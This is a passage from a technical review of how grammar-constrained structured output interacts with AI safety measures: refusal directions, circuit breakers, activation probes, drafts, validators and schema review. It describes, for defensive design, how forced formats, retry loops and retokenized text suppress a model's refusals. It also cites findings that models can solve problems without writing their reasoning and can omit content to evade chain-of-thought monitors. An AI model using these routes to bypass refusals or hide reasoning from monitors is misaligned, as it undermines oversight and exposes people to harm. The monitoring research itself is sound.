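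Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was removed at every layer and token, and refused harmless ones when it was added.

Later work found that models represent refusal with more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found regions with up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals for lack of ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing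 harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reported that in Google's Gemma-2-9B, the direction for refusing harmful requests was 75 degrees from the one for refusing requests about the model itself. Removing either direction mainly reduced the corresponding kind of refusal.

A 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after something has suppressed its refusal. A monitor that detects this representation of harmfulness could therefore work when refusal has failed.

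### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that their activations change course when they begin to produce harmful content. The training compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. Let *r*(*x*) be the copy's activations on a text *x*, and *r*′(*x*) those of the model in training. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0, \cos(r(x), r'(x))\big), \qquad L_{\text{ordinary}} = \lVert r(x) - r'(x) \rVert$$

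The cosine is 1 when two activation vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss pushes the activations on harmful text to at least a right angle from their original direction, which makes them useless for continuing that text. The second loss keeps activations on ordinary text unchanged. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

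The researchers removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the replies. With the requests included, a model that already refuses well might never have entered the state they wanted to disrupt. The model therefore learned to react to harmful text in its context regardless of what led to it.

That helps when the model didn't choose the start of its reply. In Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers reduced the rate of harmful completions after a prefilled opening from 84.9% to 3.3%. The average over ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and a standard score for conversation quality barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. But *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) notes that the protection worked poorly in conversations that became harmful over several turns.

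### What the mask removes

Under a grammar, how much of this training reaches the output follows from the masking rule, given four assumptions:

1. The engine computes the mask from the grammar and the text so far, without using the activations.
2. It applies the mask after the model has computed its logits.
3. The service makes no exception to the schema for refusals.
4. The comparison is between the same model before and after training, at the same point in the same text.

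Suppose training changes the logit of each token *v* by δ(*v*). Let *q* be the masked probabilities before training and *q*′ those after it. For any two allowed tokens *v* and *w*, the denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{q'(v)}{q'(w)} = \frac{q(v)}{q(w)} \cdot e^{\delta(v) - \delta(w)}$$

If the grammar allows only one token at a given step, that token's probability is 1 before and after training. If it allows several, training can change only their odds relative to each other, and only if it moves their logits by different amounts. If the grammar doesn't allow the stop token, its probability is 0 whatever its logit, so the model can't end the reply at that step.

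Suppose the logits at the ticket's category field are 2 for "billing", 1 for "technical" and 0 for a token that starts an apology. Safety training then raises that token's logit to 8 and changes nothing else.

| | Chance of an apology without the mask | Chance of "billing" with the mask | Constraint cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 73% | 0.09 nats |
| After training | 99.7% | 73% | 5.69 nats |

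The training worked, but only the constraint cost shows it.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* describes masking as a projection, meaning that of all distributions over the allowed tokens, the masked distribution *q* is the closest to the model's own in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Many distributions have the same projection. Training that only moves probability between an apology and everything else does not change the projection.

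A harmless case shows the same effect. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) tested models on choosing a tool for a request, including requests that no tool fits. A mask that allowed only tool names lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because it pushed the model to name a tool even when none fit. On another benchmark, where malformed answers were the main problem, masking raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 49.5% to 78.1%.

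The effect of the mask is easy to confuse with the effect of stopping early. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a grammar also determines where generation ends, so a constrained model may lose both its preferred answer and the room to explain it. The experiment therefore ran the same prompt under three conditions: free text of up to 256 tokens, free text cut off after the first line, and a masked first line. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the mask.

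### What alignment can still shape

The fourth assumption holds for one step but not for a whole output, because training also changes the model's earlier free choices and therefore the text that later steps start from. In a free-text field such as the ticket's summary, training has nearly its full effect. The prefilling result for circuit breakers suggests that alignment can still work there even after a lot of forced text.

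However, circuit breakers work by disrupting the model, so its output may not be a clear refusal. In free chat, a user can usually tell that the answer is incoherent. In a ticket, the summary could be nonsense inside valid JSON, and the category would still be "billing" or "technical" but might have little to do with the customer's message. These are predictions from the derivation, so a developer who serves such a model with a grammar should test what it writes in each field after the breaker takes effect.

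The derivation also treats the logits as fixed, but asking for a format can weaken refusal before any mask applies. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models on questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open form, an instruction to answer with only a letter lowered the probability of a refusal's first word from about 0.5 to about 0.05. Telling the model that the question was multiple choice, without requiring a letter-only answer, left much of the refusal in place.

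The question format also changed the activations. At the layer where Llama's refusal direction was strongest, the cosine between the activations and that direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for the open questions but about 0.035 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the value of about 0.03 for harmless text. To test the cause, the researchers switched off ten attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens), chosen because they raised the scores of answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal's first word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Qwen3-8B's output changed in the same way when it was told to give a letter, but the evidence from its activations was weak.

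Removing the refusal direction from the multiple-choice activations barely changed the probabilities of the letters. This fits the derivation, because a signal that favours refusing doesn't have to favour any letter over another.

These experiments used instructions without a grammar, but they suggest that the constraint cost may be an unreliable warning sign. If the format instruction has already suppressed the refusal, the model puts most of its probability on permitted answers, so the constraint cost is low even for a question that the same model would refuse in chat. A probe for the refusal direction could fail in the same way.

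### Why a probe can act where training cannot

An activation probe doesn't have to influence the next token. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activations *h* at a position by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and turns the result into a probability:

$$s_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The set of allowed tokens does not appear in this formula. When the grammar forces a token, the model still computes activations as it reads that token, and the probe can score them. If the score is too high, software outside the grammar can stop the response, hold the ticket or cancel a tool call.

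A safety model's warning can also trigger a change of grammar. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes decoding that must follow a refusal template whenever a safety model has labelled a request harmful. It proves that three ways of combining the safety model with the main model then give identical output. Forcing the text removes differences between models here too, but it also guarantees a refusal.

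Forced tokens usually have activations, but those at the end of a reply may not, because a model computes activations for a token only when it reads that token as input. Suppose a schema has only the category field. Once the model picks "billing", everything left is forced, so an engine could append the closing characters without running the model again. The model would then never compute activations at "billing", and a probe could use only those from before the choice. In such cases, a service that relies on probes should run the model once more over the completed object.

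Probes already work on responses in production. Cunningham and colleagues built one for Claude that scores every token of a response using activations from all layers. It adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. They estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

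During training, the probe's score at each position is the average of the last 16 raw scores, so one odd token can't trigger an alarm alone. Training also gives more weight to positions the probe already scores as likely harmful. Without that weighting, the probe would learn to give intermediate scores to harmless openings that appear in both harmful and harmless responses. Tickets are an extreme case because they all share the same opening, so this method should suit structured output well.

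The best version of the probe missed roughly 1.4% of the harmful responses in about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to break the safeguards. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In the production system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the final score combines both. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. These figures cover general use, so the error rate on JSON could be quite different.

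### Where the probe has to run

A probe that runs only on the prompt can't detect harm that first appears in the reply. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes Google deployed to detect requests that could help with cyberattacks. It studied only inputs and left probes on outputs to future work. Using such a probe on the response may require retraining. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that activations on generated text have a different structure from activations on a prompt, and warns against treating one as an extension of the other.

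The probe must also score text that the engine appends without sampling. A monitor that runs only when the sampler draws a token would skip that text, so the engine has to send the probe the activations for every appended position.

Processing many tokens at once changes the order of some calculations, which causes small rounding differences. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that probe accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons on prompts with different batch sizes and levels of numerical precision. Since appended text passes through the model much as a prompt does, missing positions are probably a bigger risk than rounding.

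### Combining scores from many positions

A probe gives one score per position, so the service must combine the scores into one decision. Averaging them is simplest but works badly when the harmful part is short. Suppose a JSON object has 200 tokens, 20 of which form a harmful text field. The probe gives those 20 a raw score of 3 and the rest −2. The average is −1.5, which means an 18% probability of harm. Averaging each run of ten tokens and taking the highest result instead gives 3, or 95%.

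The same problem appeared when Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones.

| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

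The last method had the best balance, and the team selected it for further tests. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. Its weighted error, which gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. Sending uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlapped.

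A fixed format also makes it harder to combine the probe's scores across tokens. Taking the highest score helps to find a single bad field, but if a forced field name such as `harassment` scores high, every object with that schema will trigger an alarm. Averaging over neighbouring tokens reduces this risk but can hide a high score on a one-token value among the forced tokens around it. A developer could first run the probe on harmless outputs with the same schema to learn how the forced parts normally score, and then judge each field separately.

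A small experiment shows how much a deception probe's result can depend on which tokens it uses. The LessWrong post *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different* describes probes trained on role-play to detect deceptive answers. It measures them by AUROC, the chance that a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 means guessing. The author replaced 912 answers with one fixed sentence that contained only the selected option. AUROC rose from 0.22 to 0.43 for a probe that averaged the whole response and fell from 0.58 to 0.39 for one that used only the last four tokens, leaving both worse than guessing. The test covered one 3-billion-parameter model, and the replacement also removed the reasoning that had made some answers deceptive. Even so, a probe's error rate is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports which tokens the probe used.

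### Training the probe on text the model did not choose

A model's activations can depend on whether it wrote the text it is reading. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models trained for chat make much more confident predictions when continuing their own text than another model's. Part of the effect comes from an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was.

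In one comparison, researchers kept the model and chat format the same but replaced the assistant's replies with another model's. The activations that track surprise and confidence moved to a nearly perpendicular part of the activation space. A probe trained only on the model's own replies could therefore receive unfamiliar activations when a grammar forces text that the model would not have written. The problem probably grows with the constraint cost, since forcing a colon that the model was already likely to write should change little. The experiment didn't test a grammar or a harmfulness probe, so it supports including forced text in training but doesn't show how often a probe would fail.

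Activations can also carry a trace of what the model was about to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers forced a model's reply to be a random word and then asked about it. The model usually called the word an accident. When the researchers had added a representation of that word to the earlier activations, the model called it intentional.

A probe can also end up detecting format instead of the property it was trained to detect. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a prompt is a test. When all the tests looked like benchmarks and all the ordinary prompts looked casual, the probes could reach nearly 100% accuracy just by recognising the format. Her remedy was to include both formats under both labels. For structured output, that means training on harmful and harmless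 examples in both chat and JSON. If all the JSON examples are harmless, the probe may learn to classify any JSON as harmless.

There is some evidence that probes can work on unfamiliar data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on synthetic data to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. The workshop abstract reports an average AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data. But *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites probes for malicious input that exceeded 98% accuracy on familiar data, then failed on other datasets because they had learned trigger words.

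That paper's remedy is to add an instruction asking the model to classify the input. This made the activations easier to separate across datasets, even when the labels were meaningless. Applying it to a finished JSON object would require running the model again. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* uses a method that needs less compute, limiting the probe to a few of the main patterns of variation in its training activations. On three deception datasets, this nearly matched probes trained on the test data, but only when the researchers picked the right patterns. Neither result is about JSON, so a developer still needs labelled JSON examples to check the probe.

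### When the same text reaches the model as different tokens

Small changes in input can change activations substantially. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), ordinary typing errors rotated the activations at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees, although the effect faded within a short distance. A probe that reads a single position is vulnerable if the error falls there.

An engine that splits forced text into unusual tokens can cause a related problem without changing any characters. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) gave models the same prompts split into different tokens. The models could still work out much of the meaning, but they refused harmful requests less often.

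Inside OLMo-2-7B, an open model, a probe recognised all 63 harmful test prompts in their normal form but only 32% of the altered ones. The accuracy of a second probe, which identified the topic, fell less, from 76% to 59%. Adding the refusal direction back made the model refuse 79% of the altered prompts it had previously answered unsafely. The model could still refuse, but the altered prompts often failed to trigger a refusal.

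The researchers then tried consistency training, which trains the model to behave on an altered prompt as a frozen copy of it behaves on the normal prompt. One variant matches the two models' next-token probabilities, and the other matches their activations at the end of the prompt. Neither needs labels or example answers.

| Training of OLMo-2-7B | Unsafe answers to altered harmful prompts | Safe prompts refused |
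|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Consistency, matching probabilities | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency, matching activations | 3.8% | 6.4% |

Both variants removed most of the unsafe answers and barely increased refusals of safe prompts, while ordinary fine-tuning more than tripled those refusals. After consistency training, the original probe detected 92% of the altered harmful prompts with the first variant and 98% with the second.

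On Llama-3.2-3B, however, every fine-tuned model refused more safe prompts than the original model. Even on OLMo-2-7B, the rate of these refusals varied two- to threefold between training runs, and the fine-tuned models lost some accuracy on standard benchmarks. A version trained only on harmful prompts refused more than a third of harmless instructions.

Training only on harmless prompts didn't solve the problem either. It reduced the distance between the last-layer activations for normal and altered harmful prompts by about three quarters, but unsafe answers fell only to 31.5%. Similar activations therefore don't guarantee similar behaviour, so a developer who compares activations across formats should also check the model's answers.

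Wolf and colleagues altered prompts, but one of their proofs suggests how to extend the training to forced text inside a reply. Varying how input text is split into tokens leaves the best achievable training loss unchanged, but doing the same to text the model is trained to generate raises the loss and may lead the model to generate unusual tokens itself. A forced field name is input that the model doesn't choose, so a developer could vary the tokens there and leave the free-text fields alone. Until someone tests this, splitting forced text in the standard way, as SGLang does, is the simpler protection.

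## Recording forced tokens and separating the answer from its format

An activation probe can flag harmful text in a ticket, but it can't show whether the model or the grammar put the text there. The constraint engine can, because at every step it has access to the tokens the grammar allows and the probabilities the model gave them. It could save both for the monitors. Other designs don't need this record. The model can answer in prose before any grammar applies, a validator can check the format of a finished answer, or the service can limit which schemas callers may use.

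### What the engine can save

Token provenance is a record of whether the model chose each token or the grammar forced it. A useful record also includes the feasible mass at each step, from which a monitor can work out the constraint cost. The cost of one step is the difference between two sums over the same logits, one for the whole vocabulary *V* and one for the allowed set *A*:

$$\ln \frac{1}{Z} = \ln \sum_{w \in V} e^{\ell(w)} - \ln \sum_{w \in A} e^{\ell(w)}$$

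The engine already needs the second sum to renormalise the masked probabilities. The first takes one extra pass over the vocabulary, before the mask overwrites the blocked logits. The engine should also use the logits from before temperature scaling, which makes sampling more or less random. Otherwise the same ticket would get different values at different temperatures. The calculation is practical, since *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* uses the feasible mass at every step to choose among several formatted answers.

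*Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (November 2026), a serving design, already labels tokens by origin, but only to speed up generation. It builds on speculative decoding, in which a small model called a drafter guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one run. The drafter works without the grammar, so it often gets field names and punctuation wrong. The engine fills in forced tokens itself and labels each position MODEL or GRAMMAR.

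Those labels seem to record which component proposed a token. If so, a drafter's guess that matches a forced token may be labeled MODEL, even though the grammar allowed nothing else. A safety monitor needs a byte-by-byte record of whether the text could have been different, and that record should mark the last free choice before each forced stretch.

Anyone who serves an open model can add this record to the engine. A developer who uses a commercial service depends on the provider to add it, because the mask and the full set of probabilities stay on the provider's servers.

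### A worked example

Suppose a customer demands a refund and the engine saves the following record for four tokens of the ticket. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Could the text have been different? | Feasible mass | Cost in nats | Most likely blocked token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `category` | No | 0.98 | 0.02 | `type` |
| `":"` | No | 0.95 | 0.05 | The same characters with a space |
| `billing` | Yes, "technical" | 0.02 | 3.91 | `refund` |
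| `","` | No | 0.90 | 0.11 | The same characters with a space |

Masking raised the log-probability of this exact sequence by 4.09 nats, making it about 60 times more likely. The `billing` step accounts for 3.91 of those nats.

A record of only the text the grammar forced would highlight the wrong tokens. Three of the four tokens were forced, but the model would almost certainly have written them anyway. The mask had its large effect at `billing`, where the grammar still allowed more than one token.

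The total constraint cost can also mislead. A 200-token output with a feasible mass of 0.98 at every step has a total of 4.04 nats, nearly the same as these four tokens, although the mask barely changed the distribution at any step. A monitor should therefore check the largest single-token cost and where it occurs, as well as the total.

### How a monitor would use the record

The simplest use of the record is to prevent false alarms. It lets a monitor discount the forum's forced field name `harassment` as evidence about the model. The monitor should still read the name, because it needs the name to interpret the value `false`.

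A service can also use the constraint cost to decide where to look more closely. In the example, the most likely blocked token was `refund`, so the developer probably needs to add a category. If it had been "Sorry", the mask might have removed a refusal, and the service could hold the ticket for review by a stronger monitor or a person.

A single blocked token is often ambiguous, since "I" could begin "I can't help with that" or "I have filed your complaint". To find out which, the service could return to that point and let the model write a sentence or two without the mask. An output monitor would then read that text alongside the ticket. The extra computation should be small, since only steps where the mask blocks a high-probability token need this check.

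The threshold has to depend on the schema and the position in it. If a model tends to start with a friendly sentence, the grammar will rule out much of the model's probability at the opening brace of every ticket. The service can measure how much probability the grammar usually rules out in each field on ordinary tickets and flag only unusual increases, but it must measure again whenever the model, prompt or schema changes.

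### Why a high cost is not evidence of harm

Forced tokens can also have a low probability just because the format differs from how the model usually writes, as in the algebra problem where the model would have opened with prose. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes a model that prefers words like "great" and "huge", which its grammar doesn't allow. In an example from *Lost in Space* (2025), Llama 3.1 picks a different digit depending on whether the permitted digits have a space in front of them.

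These mismatches are common, even on harmless prompts. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* reported feasible masses between 0.46 and 0.80 when six small models answered MATH500 problems under a mask.

Harmful requests are also rare in most services, so even an accurate threshold would mostly flag harmless tickets. Suppose one ticket in 10,000 is harmful, and the threshold catches every harmful ticket but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 tickets, the monitor would flag about 100 harmless ones and one harmful one. That may be good enough for choosing which tickets to check again, but it would be a poor reason to block them.

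No published experiment appears to have tested the constraint cost as a safety signal. The closest evidence concerns accuracy. On MATH500, the summed logarithm of the feasible mass had a correlation of 0.71 with whether the answer was correct and valid. According to the paper, however, the feasible mass measures distortion, not correctness. Choosing the draft with the lowest constraint cost out of five gave 47.0% accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 50.0% for a majority vote. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 35.2% and 39.4%.

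A small measured effect from the grammar doesn't show that a ticket is safe either. If the model would write something abusive in the summary without being forced, the grammar blocks nothing and its measured effect stays near zero. The instruction to use a format may also weaken a refusal before the mask applies, as Epifantsev and colleagues found with letter-only answers.

Training could make this signal more or less useful. GrammarRL uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to move probability towards answers that are both correct and valid. That should shrink harmless mismatches and make the remaining large ones more informative. But if the training also lowers the probability the model gives to an apology whenever it is given a schema, the most useful warning would disappear.

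### Answering first and formatting afterwards

A service can avoid much of this guesswork by letting the model answer before the grammar applies. For the help desk, the process would have four steps:

1. The model reads the customer's message and says in prose how it would handle it, without seeing the schema.
2. A monitor reads the message and the draft together.
3. If the draft passes, the model reads it again with the schema and writes the ticket under the grammar.
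4. The application compares the ticket with the draft before filing it.

Suppose a customer asks for another customer's home address. The model can decline in the draft because no mask blocks the refusal, and the monitor gets the kind of text it was built for. The application must then stop, because if it sends the refusal on to be formatted, the grammar may turn it into an ordinary billing ticket.

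Researchers developed this method to improve accuracy. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* describes a version called draft-conditioned constrained decoding. Across six models and four reasoning benchmarks, its average accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 32.9% for direct masking. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters from 15.2% to 39.0%.

Drafting took moderately more time. With requests processed in batches on one GPU, all of MATH500 took 1.78 minutes instead of 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 1.36 instead of 1.00 for the smallest. Drafting still did better when both methods had the same total number of tokens, so the gain doesn't come only from writing more. However, drafting helped little when the token limit was low. With a limit of 256 tokens, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 from 28.6% to only 29.2%,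 compared with 35.0% at a limit of 2,048.

### Whether the request or the mask does the damage

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested the same idea more broadly and reached a different conclusion about why it helps. They ran six open models and four commercial ones on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. They compared the same prompt with and without a mask to separate the performance lost by asking for a format from the performance lost by enforcing it.

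Requesting the format in the prompt lowered the open models' accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present without the mask.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* attributes the loss to the mask, which lowered its models' scores by 9 to 28 points. The two papers roughly agree on how much requesting the format reduces scores. They disagree about masking, but less when the conditions are more alike. For mathematics in JSON, the results in *The Format Tax* indicate that masking lowered scores by about 4 more points on average and 11 for the smallest model. The models, prompts and scoring also differed, so neither estimate is a reliable general rule.

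The mask can still greatly reduce accuracy in some cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano handled XML almost normally when the prompt only asked for it, but its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points under an XML grammar. It gave answers that would pass a format check but had placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." where the result belonged. Lee and colleagues think its training on structured output covered JSON and didn't carry over to XML.

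If the request for a format itself changes the model's behaviour, removing the mask isn't enough for safety, and the draft step shouldn't mention the format at all. *The Format Tax* tested a two-turn method in which the first call asks only for an answer and the second reformats it. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points, but used about twice as many tokens.

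Letting the model think first within a single call gave a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but was less reliable, improving 43 combinations and worsening 11. Anthropic leaves Claude's thinking outside the grammar, but the schema is still in the prompt while Claude thinks, so the requested format may already affect that thinking.

Evidence is mixed on how well thinking protects the answer. In one test from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 63.2% on MATH500 in free text and 51.2% with a mask on the final answer only. When a second model formatted the free-text draft instead, the score was 62.6%.

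Stronger models may gain less from separating the answer from its format. In *The Format Tax*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average when they answered in JSON, even without thinking. Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the tasks were too easy to reveal a loss in accuracy. With a long schema and hard mathematics problems, Haiku 4.5 dropped from 88.7% to 52.5%. Most of that drop came from answers that reached the length limit, and quadrupling the limit raised the score to 84.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, although that difference could be due to chance.

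Fan also found that reasoning first and formatting later recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku 4.5 and 87% for GPT-4o mini. Fan tested forced tool calls but not grammar masking. When forced to call a tool, GPT-4o mini usually wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. A monitor would usually have had only the arguments to read.

All three papers measured accuracy, but none tested whether a draft restores refusals or helps a monitor catch harmful requests. The safety argument is therefore inferred from how drafting works. The model can write the draft without any words being blocked, and the monitor reads ordinary prose.

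### When the final output departs from the draft

A check on the draft protects the ticket only if the ticket matches the draft. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, four small models kept a correct answer when formatting it in 72.9% to 83.6% of cases, so roughly one correct draft in four to six became a wrong final answer. Only 0.2% to 3.3% of wrong drafts became right answers. Copying a ticket's category is easier than restating a mathematical solution, and larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but approval of the draft still can't count as approval of the ticket.

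The application can compare the draft with the ticket. If the draft has to name a category, a simple rule can check that the ticket has the same one. Checking the summary requires a classifier that reads both texts. The comparison also catches fields that call for information missing from the draft. If a schema requires a `health_condition` and the draft discusses only a double charge, nothing in the draft supports the value in the ticket. An output monitor should then read the finished ticket, as it would without a draft.

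A draft also shows only what the model writes down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the warning, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

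One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The earlier models it tested could only do this for problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve.

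A capable model may reach its answer without writing down the important steps. This weakens a monitor that relies on thinking more than one that relies on a draft, because thinking is useful to a monitor only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A draft is a full answer, so the application can compare it with the ticket even if it doesn't show the model's reasoning. But a capable model could write a harmless draft and still put something else in the ticket, which is another reason to check the finished ticket.

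### Validating and retrying instead of masking

A service can also drop the mask and check the format afterwards. The model writes its answer freely, then an ordinary program called a validator checks the JSON against a schema. If the validator rejects the answer, the model gets the error message and tries again.

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick) compared constrained decoding with retrying up to five times using error messages, on 9,558 real schemas from JSONSchemaBench. Popular constrained decoders produced valid output for as few as 50% of the schemas. Retrying raised this to about 95% and typically added one to three seconds per schema.

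| Model and method | Schemas with valid output | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, provider's constrained decoding | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano, validation and retries | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, provider's constrained decoding | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, validation and retries | 98% | 3.1 s |

Most of the success came on the first attempt, when GPT-5 nano produced valid output for 86% of schemas and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 91%. Error messages helped most with complicated schemas. On the hardest set, GPT-5 nano reached 92.1% when it retried with error messages and 86.6% when it started over without them. The provider's constrained decoding reached 9.5%.

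Constrained decoders do badly here partly because JSON Schema can express rules that a context-free grammar can't, such as a field that is required only when another has a certain value. Engines also lack some features they could support in principle. Both models date from 2025, and providers may have added features since then, but Claude's service still rejects schemas that set a minimum or maximum for a number or limit the length of a string. The benchmark counts every schema equally, so a developer with simple schemas may never run into the problem.

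*Good-Enough Structured Generation* uses "coverage" to mean the share of schemas with valid output. *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, uses it to mean how well engines support the features of JSON Schema. Neither meaning refers to how much text a safeguard reads. A method with 95% coverage in the first sense can still produce a harmful summary in every valid JSON output.

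Dropping the mask does help with refusals, because the model can write one in any words it likes. The validator then rejects it, and the retry loop can undo the benefit. Suppose a model refuses a request nine times out of ten and otherwise writes a valid ticket. If the attempts are independent, a first try and five retries have a 47% chance of producing a ticket:

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$$

Retrying until the output is valid is therefore also a constraint, applied to the whole answer instead of each token. Sending an error message after a refusal could add to the pressure, because it presents the refusal as a mistake. The loop should check for a refusal before it runs the validator, stop if it finds one, and save the number of attempts. Many failed attempts, like a high constraint cost, suggest that the model was unlikely to write this output on its own, but both usually have an innocent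 cause, such as a complicated schema.

### Limiting the schemas that callers can use

The designs so far accept any schema the caller sends. A service can instead keep a list of reviewed schemas. The caller sends a schema's name and the server looks up the approved text, so no unreviewed field name or description reaches the model through the schema.

A reviewer would read the field names, descriptions and allowed values as instructions to the model, check that the schema gives the model a way to decline, and decide which monitors apply to each free-text field. At the help desk, which has a single ticket schema, the review might take an hour, and another hour after each change.

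A platform whose customers write their own schemas can't review each one by hand. It can restrict the features instead, for example by limiting the length of descriptions and fixed values, or by accepting JSON schemas but not complete custom grammars. A program can enforce these rules immediately. They reduce how much text a caller can add through the schema, but they don't check what the text means.

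Anthropic shows that a large service can restrict schemas. It rejects schemas that refer to themselves, allows at most 24 optional fields and 16 fields with alternative types per request, and stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds. These limits exist to keep compilation fast. They do little for safety, since schemas can still contain descriptions, fixed values and text patterns. They can even make safety measures slightly harder to add, because a decline option like the help desk's uses `anyOf`, which counts towards the limit of 16.

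Reviewing a schema has no effect on the customer's message or on what the model writes in the summary. An approved schema can also be wrong for a particular message, so sensitive uses still need the prompt and schema to be checked together.

### Comparing the four designs

| Design | What it covers | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token record with feasible mass | Which text the grammar forced, and how far the mask changed each step | One extra sum per token, some storage, and access to the decoder | Harm the model writes willingly, and refusals that the format request has already weakened |
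| Draft, check, then format | The answer in prose, before any grammar applies | 13% to 46% more time in one study, about twice the tokens in another | Changes made during formatting, and reasoning the model doesn't write down |
| Validation with retries | The format of the finished output, including rules that masks can't enforce | Typically one to three seconds, and sometimes no valid output at all | Harmful content in a valid object, and refusals that the loop treats as errors |
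| Reviewed or restricted schemas | The words and choices that the schema supplies | Reviewers' time, or fewer features for callers | The user's message and everything the model writes in free text |

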